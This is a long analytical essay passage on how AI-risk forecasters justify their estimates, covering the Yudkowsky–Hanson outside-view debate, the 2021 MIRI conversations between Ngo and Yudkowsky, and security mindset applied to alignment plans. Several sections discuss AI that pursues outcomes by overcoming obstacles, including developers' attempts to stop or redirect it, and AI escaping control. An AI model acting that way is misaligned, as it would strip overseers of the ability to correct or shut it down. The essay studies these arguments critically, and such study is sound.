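In October 2005 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are almost like repeated draws from the same source. He thought that AI, unlike the curriculum team's project, had no such cases, so there was no outside view of when it would arrive, and anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just plain screwed".

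Hanson proposed a reference class anyway, consisting of predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Someone could collect these and count how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had an idea of what he would find when he chose that class. He asked why they shouldn't use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Whoever collected the cases would also have to decide which ones counted, and would tend to remember those that fit their thesis.

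Hanson replied by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat problems as unique even when useful statistics are available. He thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", and cited simple formulas that often beat expert intuition. Researchers had checked those formulas against real outcomes, but nobody had checked whether a crude reference class improves forecasts of something as unusual as AI.

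Yudkowsky did not yet claim in these messages that an inside view would do better. He made a limited claim of that kind in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), where he sorted problems by how well people understand their causes:

- If people understand every part precisely, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first Moon rocket. He called this the strong inside view.
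- If a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be optimistic about it, as with textbooks, they should use the outside view.
- If a problem is new and its underlying causes have changed, both methods fail. The best anyone can do is a weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the considerations are lopsided.

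His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers had produced that trend. He argued that if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up regardless of the past trend, but he was not willing to say how fast it would become.

Hanson preferred to extend a longer trend. Growth had jumped to a faster rate with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he thought the next jump might bring an economy that doubled every week to a month. But he put the chance that this pattern wouldn't continue at a quarter to a half. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He thought they differed partly because Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, which no wider community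 had tested on other problems.

Neither method has a convincing record here. The two men mostly discussed AI that people would code by hand or copy from human brains, but developers built today's leading systems by training neural networks on data. Yudkowsky also admitted that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which a weak inside view and a simple trend made conflicting predictions whose accuracy could be compared.

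*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a possible example of a change that an engineer could have foreseen by thinking about its causes. The speed of individual processors rose for decades, then stalled around 2004 because of problems with power and heat. A reader asked whether anyone had predicted the stall. A researcher who went through the industry's published roadmaps reported that they had identified the physical obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But he found nobody who had predicted that engineers would fail to overcome them, and the processor speed targets in the roadmaps published from 2001 to 2005 were far too high. People who understood the causes knew where the difficulty lay, but not whether anyone would solve it. Similarly, a forecaster who has identified a serious obstacle to controlling AI still has to judge whether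 anyone will overcome it.

### Reference class tennis

By 2010 people on LessWrong were using the outside view to dismiss the idea of AI transforming the world. One user put it in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Hanson put AI in a class with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish. He called this "reference class tennis". Each side can choose a class that gives the answer it already favored, and the statistics don't determine which class to use.

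He thought people were wrongly using the homework experiments to support a different kind of argument. If a student has finished her last three assignments a day before the deadline, you can reasonably predict that she will do so again without considering her reasons for expecting this time to be different. The experiments don't justify ignoring such reasons when the subject is self-improving AI.

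Hanson answered that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a scale. People move from the outside end toward the inside end as they rely less on features that are easy to observe and that many others have found useful, and more on hidden concepts and long chains of inference. On this account, an inside view isn't necessarily wrong, but its user must show more before others should rely on it.

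As a compromise, the 2013 post proposed using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and speaking of "an" outside view instead of "the" outside view. This makes it harder to win an argument by picking one class. But someone still has to choose the weights, and for AI there is no obvious way to do that except by judgment.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, had once urged people to use the outside view much more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he asked them to stop using the term. He listed what people had meant by "outside view" and "inside view", drawing on what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations.

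| What people called an outside view | What people called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of how something works |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that one |
| Deferring to many people, as in surveys or markets | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| A starting probability, sometimes from raw intuition | Intuition from imagining the case in detail |
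| Combining several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Any model at all |
| Correcting for a suspected bias | Expertise in the subject |
| Distrusting claims because they sound weird | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive | The same model |

He guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved reference classes. His examples still make the problem clear. Someone who said a catastrophe was unlikely "on the outside view" might have a dataset, or might only think it sounded like science fiction. In both cases, the claim benefited from the credibility that reference class forecasting had earned.

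Intuition appears in both columns, so the two terms don't separate hunches from calculations. Kokotajlo suggested plainer words that do. He would call a number a wild guess if the speaker might have given a different one yesterday, and an intuition if the speaker had thought about it a lot and it seemed stable. By that test, Hinton's 10 to 20% looks more like an intuition than the wild guess he says it is, since he has kept giving it, though a stable figure can still be wrong.

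Two reviews on LessWrong defended the old terms. One reviewer objected that the point of avoiding a word is to work out what you mean by it, not to give it up permanently. The other thought the items on each list did have something in common, because outside views look for patterns and inside views look for mechanisms. Kokotajlo doubted that this was the distinction that mattered for judging evidence, and he stood by his advice. A listener can't judge how much to trust a view just from knowing whether it rests on a pattern or a mechanism, because a pattern can come from a thousand measured cases or one loose analogy, and a mechanism can be a tested theory or something a person merely pictures.

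### An inside view as a person's own model

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda used "inside view" in the newer sense in early 2022. He meant a clear model and argument that leads from basic beliefs about the world to a conclusion, such as that work on AI safety matters, without relying on what other people think. He contrasted this with deferring to people he respected, and noted that forecasters like Tetlock used the term differently.

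As a newcomer, Nanda heard that he needed an inside view, and he found this so stressful that he nearly left the field. He came to think that people overrated inside views, at least as a way of reaching the truth. His own feel to him like how the world is, but other people have contradictory ones that feel just as compelling to them, so they can't all be right. He suggested picking five respected alignment researchers and either taking a majority vote or choosing one at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicted, without offering data, that even these crude methods would be right more often than the vast majority of inside views.

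Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the main reason to form an inside view is to do better research. In his example, an expert named Alice tells Bob to work on making AI systems robust, but Bob thinks a different problem matters more. If Bob had to bet on who was right, he should bet on Alice. But he doesn't share the detailed understanding behind her advice, so he might have a 1% chance of making useful progress on her problem and a 50% chance on his own. Unless her problem is more than 50 times as valuable, he should work on his. A researcher can therefore have good reason to develop and act on a model they don't expect to be true.

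This is why it matters which probability a person publishes. Suppose a researcher's own model gives a 60% chance of catastrophe, while nine others she considers equally competent each get 10% from theirs. If she gives all ten models equal weight, her overall probability is 15%. She could honestly call either number her p(doom). If all ten people publish only their overall probabilities, a listener will hear 15% from each of them and may think their models agree on that number, although none of the models gives it. Nanda tries to keep the two kinds of belief separate because people who adopt each other's conclusions can easily mistake the resulting agreement for independent support.

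Nanda and Shah also disagreed about how people acquire inside views. Nanda advised newcomers to do research and let their views develop along the way. Shah said his overall view of AI risk had come mostly from months of reading, thinking and talking to other students. He said his early research had contributed little, since nobody can run experiments on AI that doesn't exist yet. If he is right, a researcher's practical experience may support her views on a narrow technical problem but add little support for her p(doom).

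### What the planning experiments can't settle

Psychologists' evidence that inside views are unreliable is about people planning their own work, such as students predicting when they will finish an essay. A high p(doom) is an inside view in the newer sense of the term, so that evidence doesn't discredit a causal model of how AI systems acquire goals. To cast doubt on the model, a critic has to find a mistake in it or show that people who build models of that kind usually go wrong.

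Because of the same gap, a pessimist can't use the experiments as support either. Showing that a reference class doesn't fit AI removes one argument for a low estimate without providing evidence for a high one. In 2008, Yudkowsky classed his own understanding of intelligence as a weak inside view. Such a view might justify thinking that catastrophe is much more likely than not, if the considerations are lopsided, but it is hard to see how loose, qualitative conclusions could justify 95% rather than 80%.

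The newer sense also blurs the difference between tacit and explicit grounds. One researcher may have a written model whose assumptions others can check. Another may have only a strong feeling that comes from imagining the future in detail, or the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 he couldn't easily convey. Calling all of these "inside views" can make a feeling sound like a model, or lead a critic to dismiss a model as a feeling.

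### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's proposal didn't get rid of the terms. Writers still link to his essay, for example in a December 2025 update from his own forecasting group and a June 2026 post that calls p(doom) a dumb meme. These links show that people still know his objection, but not how many follow his advice.

Reference pages still give the older meaning first. LessWrong's glossary defines the outside view as an estimate from similar past cases and notes that the meaning has since expanded. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the forecasting sense and then two others. In one, an inside view is what a person concludes alone, before considering that others disagree. In the other, it is the first-person perspective, such as a depressed patient's own understanding of their behavior rather than an explanation based on brain chemistry.

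A researcher who says "my inside view is 40%" could therefore mean that she calculated the number from a model, that it is her opinion before she defers to anyone, or that it is how likely catastrophe feels when she pictures the next ten years. A listener can find out which she means by asking what she would change in her reasoning to get 20%, and what number she would give after considering her colleagues' views.

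## The 2021 MIRI conversations and understanding that is hard to pass on

Asking a forecaster for the reasons behind her inside view helps only if she can give them. In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of text conversations in which Yudkowsky repeatedly said that he didn't know how to convey his understanding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, hosted them on Discord and published the transcripts almost unedited. Soares moderated, and other researchers, including Christiano, Cotra and Shah, joined later conversations.

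Yudkowsky opened by saying that alignment was extremely difficult, that some people didn't seem to think so, and that they ought to settle the matter. Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align an AI of unlimited ability. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought AI systems might do most of the alignment research before they became that dangerous.

Before MIRI published the transcripts, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to call anything in them his main idea. He said he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on, so a different partner would have drawn out different arguments. The transcripts therefore show which of Yudkowsky's grounds Ngo doubted, but they don't fully state why Yudkowsky expects a catastrophe.

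### Red cars and blue cars

On September 5 they discussed whether people could build an AI that was brilliant at science or mathematics but had little tendency to pursue goals in the world. Ngo thought this was possible because evolution had shaped humans to survive and compete, whereas developers could train an AI mainly on intellectual problems. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning without behaving much like an agent.

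Yudkowsky replied that these abilities have too much in common. A system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not you want it to. He thought skill at research and skill at taking over the world overlap in a similar way, but that seeing this takes a deep theoretical understanding of intelligence, which is hard to convey.

So Yudkowsky tried an argument that Ngo could accept without sharing his understanding. He argued that someone who doesn't know what proving theorems involves will imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. That person can still work out which way learning the details would change their view, and can adjust it now. Suppose Ngo thinks there is a 40% chance that great skill at science comes with dangerous abilities. If he thinks that learning Yudkowsky's theory is equally likely to raise this to 60% or leave it at 40%,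 he should already be at 50%, the average of the two.

Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction. People who don't know how different human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example that people who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

This reply removes most of the argument's force. If learning the details is as likely to lower Ngo's 40% to 20% as to raise it to 60%, he should stay at 40%. He would have to know something about how the abilities work to tell which bias is larger, but the argument was meant to work without that knowledge.

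### The homework

On September 8 Yudkowsky compared his situation to arguing with people who want to build perpetual motion machines. He could convince someone that one design wouldn't work, but they would return with a more complicated one, and eventually they could no longer follow the refutation. He wanted them to see the principle that rules out every design. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about students in Brazil who had learned that reflection from "a medium with an index" polarizes light, but hadn't realized this applied to sunlight reflected off water.

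Yudkowsky wanted people to see a principle he called consequentialism, which here means searching for actions that lead to a particular outcome. A cat does this crudely. If the mouse is somewhere else, the cat moves differently but still catches it. Ngo imagined an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky allowed that such an AI might be a little safer, but thought it would become dangerous as soon as someone described the real world to it, even if nothing else inside it changed. He thought the danger lay in the work people wanted done and not in how the AI did it.

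He thought people would need exercises to see this. He recalled believing as a small child that there might be a clever way to add 3 to 5 and get 7. Some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and understand at once that the order never matters, while others need to see it again with apples and then with money. He said he had a particular mathematical talent in this area and so had needed fewer exercises than others would. He didn't know which ones to give them.

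He did know something about how he had acquired the concept. The examples of human intelligence and evolution hadn't been enough. He understood it when he wrote a story about time travel, in which events had to unfold so that the traveler would go back and cause them. He later told people to imagine a dangerous AI as a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips, but he didn't think this had worked for them.

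So Yudkowsky could trace part of his understanding to particular examples, which makes it less mysterious than "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" suggests. But one of the three examples was fiction he had written, which could teach him a concept without showing that real AI systems would fit it. A child can prove she has finished her arithmetic homework by getting new sums right. Yudkowsky didn't say how anyone could tell that a person had finished his homework, except by whether that person came to see what he saw.

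Ngo said that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky replied that this was "what it could potentially feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction". He may have been right, but a person who correctly sees that an abstraction is empty would feel the same way.

Soares then wrote his own explanation, in which he compared a plan strong enough to steer history to a laser, which is powerful because its light waves line up. In a weak plan, the parts work against each other. For example, a plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then those two apples for four oranges, loses an orange. A strong plan avoids such waste and corrects for obstacles. An AI's developers want its plans to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it, and Soares thought that was a very unnatural exception to build in.

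Ngo later said that he had a reasonable outline of the concept and could think of an analogy about as good as the laser. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling because he understood its details better or because he had different intuitions about how far to trust abstract ideas. Of these two explanations, only the first would give others a reason to defer to Yudkowsky.

### Ngo asks for predictions

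When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on September 14, they began with Yudkowsky's argument, from his debates with Hanson, that AI could become far more powerful by improving its own design. Developers then made rapid progress by a simpler method, training larger networks with more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument hadn't been false, but other things had happened first. Ngo pointed out that a forecast based on it had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such premises aloud. Ngo thought the argument about consequentialism needed the same premise before anyone could conclude that AI would cause extinction.

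Ngo then asked what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory, the formal theory behind Yudkowsky's concept. The theory describes an agent that weighs each possible outcome by its value and its probability. Ngo worried that when people already know the evidence, they easily overestimate how strongly it supports an elegant theory. He thought making predictions that could turn out false was close to the only reliable protection. He also found it strange that a theory could imply so much about future AI yet yield no new predictions that people could check now.

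Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes many predictions, but that they seem too obvious to count. It predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them making it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. A theory that got human origins wrong might have predicted that people would enjoy rolling down hills instead.

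Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but said that any theory can be made to fit them. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only when people derive the theory's consequences incorrectly. Ngo said that they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

A calculation shows what each of them gets right. Suppose only one in ten sweeping theories that seem to fit the known facts is good, and a bad one has a 5% chance of making a surprising prediction that comes true by luck.

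| Chance that a good theory makes a surprising correct prediction | Probability that the theory is good if it makes one | Probability that it is good if it makes none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

If Yudkowsky is right that even a good theory of this kind makes few surprising predictions, the bottom row applies, and their absence hardly counts against his theory. But the theory's probability also stays close to its initial 10%. His reply explains why Ngo hadn't refuted the theory, but it gives Ngo little reason to believe it. Obvious predictions don't support the theory either, because rival theories make them too.

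Yudkowsky also said that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans. In his view, people can either reason carefully about those two or profess humility while quietly relying on some other theory. He later pointed out that much of an essay by Christiano that Ngo found persuasive explains why its theories shouldn't be expected to fit the history of human evolution. If Ngo demands advance predictions only from pessimists, his standard is unfair. But the fair response is to trust both theories less, which would not support Yudkowsky's confidence.

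Yudkowsky also replied that superforecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murkier subjects, often without a clearly stated theory. This is the best precedent he gave for relying on unexplained judgment, but people trust superforecasters because organizers have scored hundreds of their forecasts. Superforecasters therefore meet Ngo's demand for successful predictions, even though they don't explain their reasoning.

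Yudkowsky said that he allowed for the weakness of his evidence. On a question of thermodynamics, he would have said that the machine couldn't work. Here he said only that it looked that way and that people should watch for a miracle. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and follows that guess with less confidence than he would follow a map. Even with this allowance, he put the chance of being saved by a miracle below 10%.

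Some of that pessimism didn't depend on the concept. Later the same day, Yudkowsky predicted that governments would probably not prepare for advanced AI, because they hadn't prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 or for pandemics before 2020. Anyone can examine this evidence without doing homework. Ngo drew a different lesson from the pandemic, that governments may restrict a new technology at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He offered this as a sign that Yudkowsky was picking out the pessimistic readings, not as his main forecast. Yudkowsky found the suggestion absurdly optimistic, though he admitted that he hadn't foreseen the lockdowns.

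### A crisp abstraction or an evocative metaphor

After MIRI published the transcripts, Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument in the comments. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was judging two different kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers confirmed it impressively when they used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory, arithmetic and calculus, he argued, are valid whatever the world is like, so they shouldn't need to be confirmed by predictions of this kind. For him, the proper question was how we know that a particular thing, such as a planet's orbit, behaves as the mathematics describes.

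Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether expected utility made sense outside the narrow settings where mathematicians had defined it. The idea is precise when an agent chooses between bets with stated odds. When Yudkowsky extends it to cats, humans and future AI, it might still be precise, or it might be a loose analogy, like calling an economy turbulent because money "flows". If the investor George Soros said that his theory of "reflexivity" in markets predicted some event, Ngo would have no way to tell whether it did.

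He said the most reliable way to settle this would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction. That had proved very difficult, so his backup plan was to ask for impressive advance predictions. He compared this to asking people to bet, which helps separate real predictions from explanations they make up afterwards.

This is a reasonable way to treat a claim to tacit knowledge, since it lets a person succeed without explaining anything. Yudkowsky was right that mathematics doesn't need a successful prediction like that of Neptune. But "powerful AI will by default search for ways to achieve outcomes, and people won't be able to control the search" is a claim about machines, and by his own account someone has to show that the machines resemble the abstraction.

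The alignment researcher John Wentworth showed that the theory could produce new predictions. Bacteria convert some nutrients and energy carriers into others through chemical reactions. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable ingredients into less valuable products. If they found an exception, they should also find that the cell gained something useful from it, and if they didn't, this would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. But if the prediction held, it would only show that utility describes what evolution does to bacteria. Ngo and Yudkowsky could both expect that result and still disagree about whether a trained AI would be controllable.

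Wentworth also said he knew the kind of understanding Yudkowsky meant. He relied on it heavily, thought many people lacked it, and didn't know a fast way to teach it. But he recommended taking courses in physics and economics and looking for uses of their ideas unlike any the courses had covered. His testimony makes it somewhat more likely that Yudkowsky was describing a real skill, but it isn't fully independent, since Wentworth belongs to a community that has read Yudkowsky's essays for years.

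### Reasons that Yudkowsky would not give

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the argument that learning more would move people toward Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's example was an estimate of how much computing power a human-level AI would need, based on a comparison with the human brain. He thought that anyone who learned how such an AI would use computation would stop trusting the comparison.

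Ngo replied that learning more had moved him the other way. He had once found it fairly compelling that AI would suddenly become far more capable because humans had done so after splitting from the other apes. After looking into the details, he concluded that the human leap came partly from the beginnings of culture, and that nothing similar would happen while people were training AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own, since developers can run more of it. Ngo said this argument, too, had seemed weaker after he looked into it.

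Ngo's experience is a counterexample to the claim that learning the specifics predictably moves people toward Yudkowsky's position. But one person's experience doesn't refute a claim about what most people would learn, and Ngo may have studied the wrong details. Soares took Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming to know how to argue for exactly what Ngo cared about.

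He then explained why he had tried to argue without giving specifics. If he had a true theory of how to build a very capable AI, revealing it would be a disservice to the world, and if the theory was false, an argument based on it would be unsound. So some of what sounded like understanding he couldn't express was information he was withholding.

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky said that nothing specific came to mind, and that his model led him to expect such knowledge only in rare flashes. Ngo then suggested a test in which people who score low on intelligence tests would study an economics textbook for a month, and their answers would be compared with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks in that way, and that a fairer test would have people read a thousand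 online arguments about inflation and imitate them. He also thought that rearranging other people's sentences had almost nothing to do with the ability to do science. They didn't settle on an experiment.

### Shimi's reconstruction

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, found the conversations so frustrating that he reread many of Yudkowsky's older essays to work out what Yudkowsky meant. He concluded that Yudkowsky's "deep knowledge" is a compressed account of which kinds of hypotheses tend to be right, and that it is mostly useful for ruling things out. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears. Someone with deep knowledge of AI could similarly reject a safety plan, even if they couldn't predict when advanced AI will arrive or what it will look like.

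Yudkowsky's model for this was Einstein, who was confident in general relativity before astronomers had tested it. Shimi first took the theory itself to be the deep knowledge. He later decided that Yudkowsky meant the ideas about what physical laws look like that had led Einstein to the theory. On this picture, a scientist rules out most of the alternatives before the experiment. Suppose there are a million equally likely theories of gravity. If those ideas rule out all but ten, the probability of each remaining theory rises from one in a million to 10%, which multiplies its odds by about 111,000. An experiment that then raises one of the ten from 10% to 80% multiplies its odds by only 36.

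But the calculation assumes that the ideas keep the correct theory on the list. A false conviction about what physical laws look like would narrow the list just as much and leave only wrong theories on it. One commenter, drawing on a correction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that even Einstein spent over a year on a wrong track, and that he came back partly because his calculations didn't match the observed orbit of Mercury. Shimi accepted this but thought that Einstein had still narrowed the possibilities enormously. Alignment theorists have no comparable observation that would reveal their mistakes.

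A reader also complained in the comments that Yudkowsky's side of the debate amounted to "Trust me". Yudkowsky said that he had done the homework, that others hadn't, and that he couldn't tell them what it was. The reader thought that Yudkowsky's intelligence and the times he had been right before justified only a small change of mind. The reader added that science consists largely of publishing the homework so that others can find mistakes in it.

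Shimi sympathized, but he argued that critics could check Yudkowsky's knowledge. They could identify the successful theories it is supposed to compress, then test whether the compressed version yields those theories without extra assumptions and whether it rules out many wrong answers on other problems. Shimi understood why people might not want to do that much work, but he distinguished their reluctance from the claim that there was no way to check.

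His distinction is fair, but one part of the check is weaker than the other. Anyone who tests whether the ideas lead back to known theories already has the answers, so they face the hindsight problem that worried Ngo. Applying the ideas to other problems is a real test if the critic writes down what the ideas rule out before learning the answer. This is a form of the advance prediction Ngo demanded, and it suits deep knowledge better because the critic predicts what will fail rather than what will happen. Shimi was trying to interpret Yudkowsky, and he proposed the check without carrying it out.

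### Since the conversations

Ngo had not changed his mind much by the end of the September 14 conversation. He expected his views to shift as he thought it over, though probably not most of the way to Yudkowsky's. In the comments he said he might one day write his own explanation of consequentialism, hoping that a different angle would help.

Yudkowsky also kept trying to explain his view. The book he and Soares published in 2025 presents the case that AI would cause human extinction to general readers, who can't be expected to work through exercises first. Yudkowsky might think that critics of particular steps, such as MacAskill and Collier, are proposing more perpetual motion machines. But if a step in the book is weak, the possibility that he and Soares may understand something they couldn't put into writing gives readers no reason to accept it.

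## Security mindset as a claimed skill of judgment

Yudkowsky has also linked his understanding of AI to the security mindset, which is computer security experts' term for a skill at finding flaws. In computer security, people can find out who has this skill because attackers and researchers actually break systems. It is harder to tell whether a critic of AI safety plans has it.

### Ants by mail

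In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to fill in with an address where the company would send them. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He uses "security mindset" to mean this habit of asking how someone could make a thing fail.

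Schneier thinks cryptography is far easier to teach than the security mindset, but he was hopeful about a University of Washington course in which students reviewed the security of everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car when she gave only her last name. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* sets a similar exercise, in which students earn points for posting observations. Neither Schneier's account nor the points show whether students got better at finding real flaws.

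Others doubted that the habit was special to security. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply to Schneier, argues that universities have trained people to question hidden assumptions for centuries. Engineers commented under Schneier's essay that they think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly plan for accidents such as floods and lightning, while security experts plan for an intelligent attacker looking for the weak point.

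### Ordinary paranoia and the safety story

In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security professional tells a philanthropist that the security mindset has an easier half and a harder half. The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is looking for mistakes in your own reasons for thinking a system is safe.

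The main example is a file of passwords. Amber would encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else, so a thief has to find both. Coral asks why Amber doesn't use seven keys. Someone who has found the first two has probably found a way around all the hiding places, so the other five add little. Coral would store only a scrambled version of each password, produced by a calculation that is very hard to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored version, so it never has to keep the password. The system's safety then depends much less on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

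Coral wants every design to have a "safety-story", an argument for why it is safe that rests on as few assumptions as possible. She also wants the assumptions to be plain facts rather than hopes such as "nobody can guess the password". Better assumptions would be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, roughly a million billion equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The chance of guessing a particular password is then at most about 1 in 1,100. Anyone can check this arithmetic and ask whether the two assumptions are true.

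A skill can be tacit even if its results are not. Coral calls the mindset "not entirely effable" and can't teach Amber to come up with better designs, but she can write down why a design is safe. A critic of AI safety plans could work the same way. She may need talent to notice a weak assumption, but once she has noticed it, she can usually name it.

Coral thinks that few people have the harder half of security mindset. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she says that it is separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that people without it struggle to recognize it in others, so investors looking for a security expert would probably choose someone who merely sounds careful. When Amber asked in the first dialogue how Coral knew that she had the skill herself, Coral warned readers not to underestimate their own talent, which doesn't answer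 the question.

A reader of the second dialogue described how one medical equipment company solved the investors' problem by putting one of its own developers in charge of security. He spent years working with consultants and going to security conferences until he could tell who was good. The people he learned from could check each other's claims by breaking into systems.

### Writing the list unprompted

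Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. He says he worked these out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into them. He doesn't know how to train this ability in others, but thinks it probably relates to security mindset. He would consider someone his peer only if they could write the list from scratch without prompting, not if they merely read it and agreed, and he saw little sign that anybody else could write it.

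Other researchers had already published parts of the case. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* guessed that Yudkowsky would regard such work as prompted by earlier ideas. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky had started from nothing, given Yudkowsky's own account of how his views developed. Shimi has pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI before he saw these problems.

Writing a list of dangers shows that a person can think of them without help, but the dangers may not be real. Someone good at imagining disasters would pass this test. Someone who had thought of the same dangers and found them unlikely would have no reason to write the list, and so would seem to lack the skill.

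Yudkowsky also mentions a better test, which is to find and fix the mistakes in his list. He is sure that some of his analysis is mistaken, and says that correcting it takes the same ability as writing the list. Christiano soon published a reply that accepted about half of the list and disputed much of the rest, but judging whether he passed the test requires knowing which of the disputed points are wrong.

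### How computer security deals with false alarms

Security researchers have a custom for settling such disputes, which the pseudonymous writer lc describes in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). However convincing the argument for a flaw, the researcher gets credit only after demonstrating it with a proof of concept (POC), ideally in a real product and at least in a toy program.

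According to lc, the field needs this custom because people lose so little credibility for false warnings. If a predicted attack happens, people remember who predicted it, and if it doesn't, they forget the warning within a few years. Beginners also keep inventing attacks that almost work but fail because of a detail the defenders had thought of. Lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board. So even in the field where the mindset comes from, people don't trust it without a demonstration.

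One reviewer of lc's post pointed out that nobody could safely demonstrate that a superintelligent AI would escape control, and suggested that people who have arguments but no demonstration should admit they are unsure. Researchers can demonstrate flaws in small AI systems, but they often disagree about what the results mean for larger ones.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives an example in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Some researchers worried that training could produce "optimization demons", patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in the training process. Someone built a simple case of this with a model that had 16 adjustable dimensions. About two and a half years later, someone else raised the number to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems are less prone to the problem. People still disagreed about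 whether it mattered for real AI.

### A critic who rejects everything

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he can immediately point out gaping holes in every candidate plan. This could mean that he is very good at finding flaws and every plan is bad, or that he would reject any plan, good or bad.

| Critic | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Correct verdicts | Bayes factor of a rejection | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
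|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 1 | none accepted |
| Fairly skilled | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 4 | 31% |
| Very skilled | 86 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 95% | 9.6 | 69% |

The critic who rejects everything is right about every bad proposal and gives more correct verdicts than the fairly skilled critic. But those rejections are worthless as evidence because the critic rejects good proposals too, and the same problem affects the intuitions of the researcher who found nearly every plan hopeless. The fairly skilled critic is more useful to someone choosing what to fund, because a proposal this critic accepts is about three times as likely to work as one picked at random.

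To tell these critics apart, we need some proposals that are known to work. If all 100 were bad, a perfect critic and one who rejects everything would give identical verdicts. Yudkowsky could fairly say that all the proposals we actually have are bad, and that nobody criticizes physicists for rejecting every perpetual motion machine. But physicists also accept designs for ordinary engines, which shows that they don't reject machines out of habit.

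Yudkowsky accepts some designs. In his dialogue, he endorses scrambling passwords, and he prefers an AI that stops for human approval after improving by a set amount to one that is safe only if it improves slowly. These choices show that he has standards, but other people had already tested the password design, and nobody knows whether the AI design would be enough.

In a fairer test, researchers could plant flaws in half of a set of sound training plans for small AI systems, then ask critics to identify each flaw before anyone runs the plans. A critic who rejected every plan would be wrong about half of them. Readers of the second dialogue suggested a similar test for computer security, with contests and prizes for breaking a design. Passing the AI test would be evidence of skill with small systems, but experts' skills often carry over to neighboring tasks less well than the experts expect.

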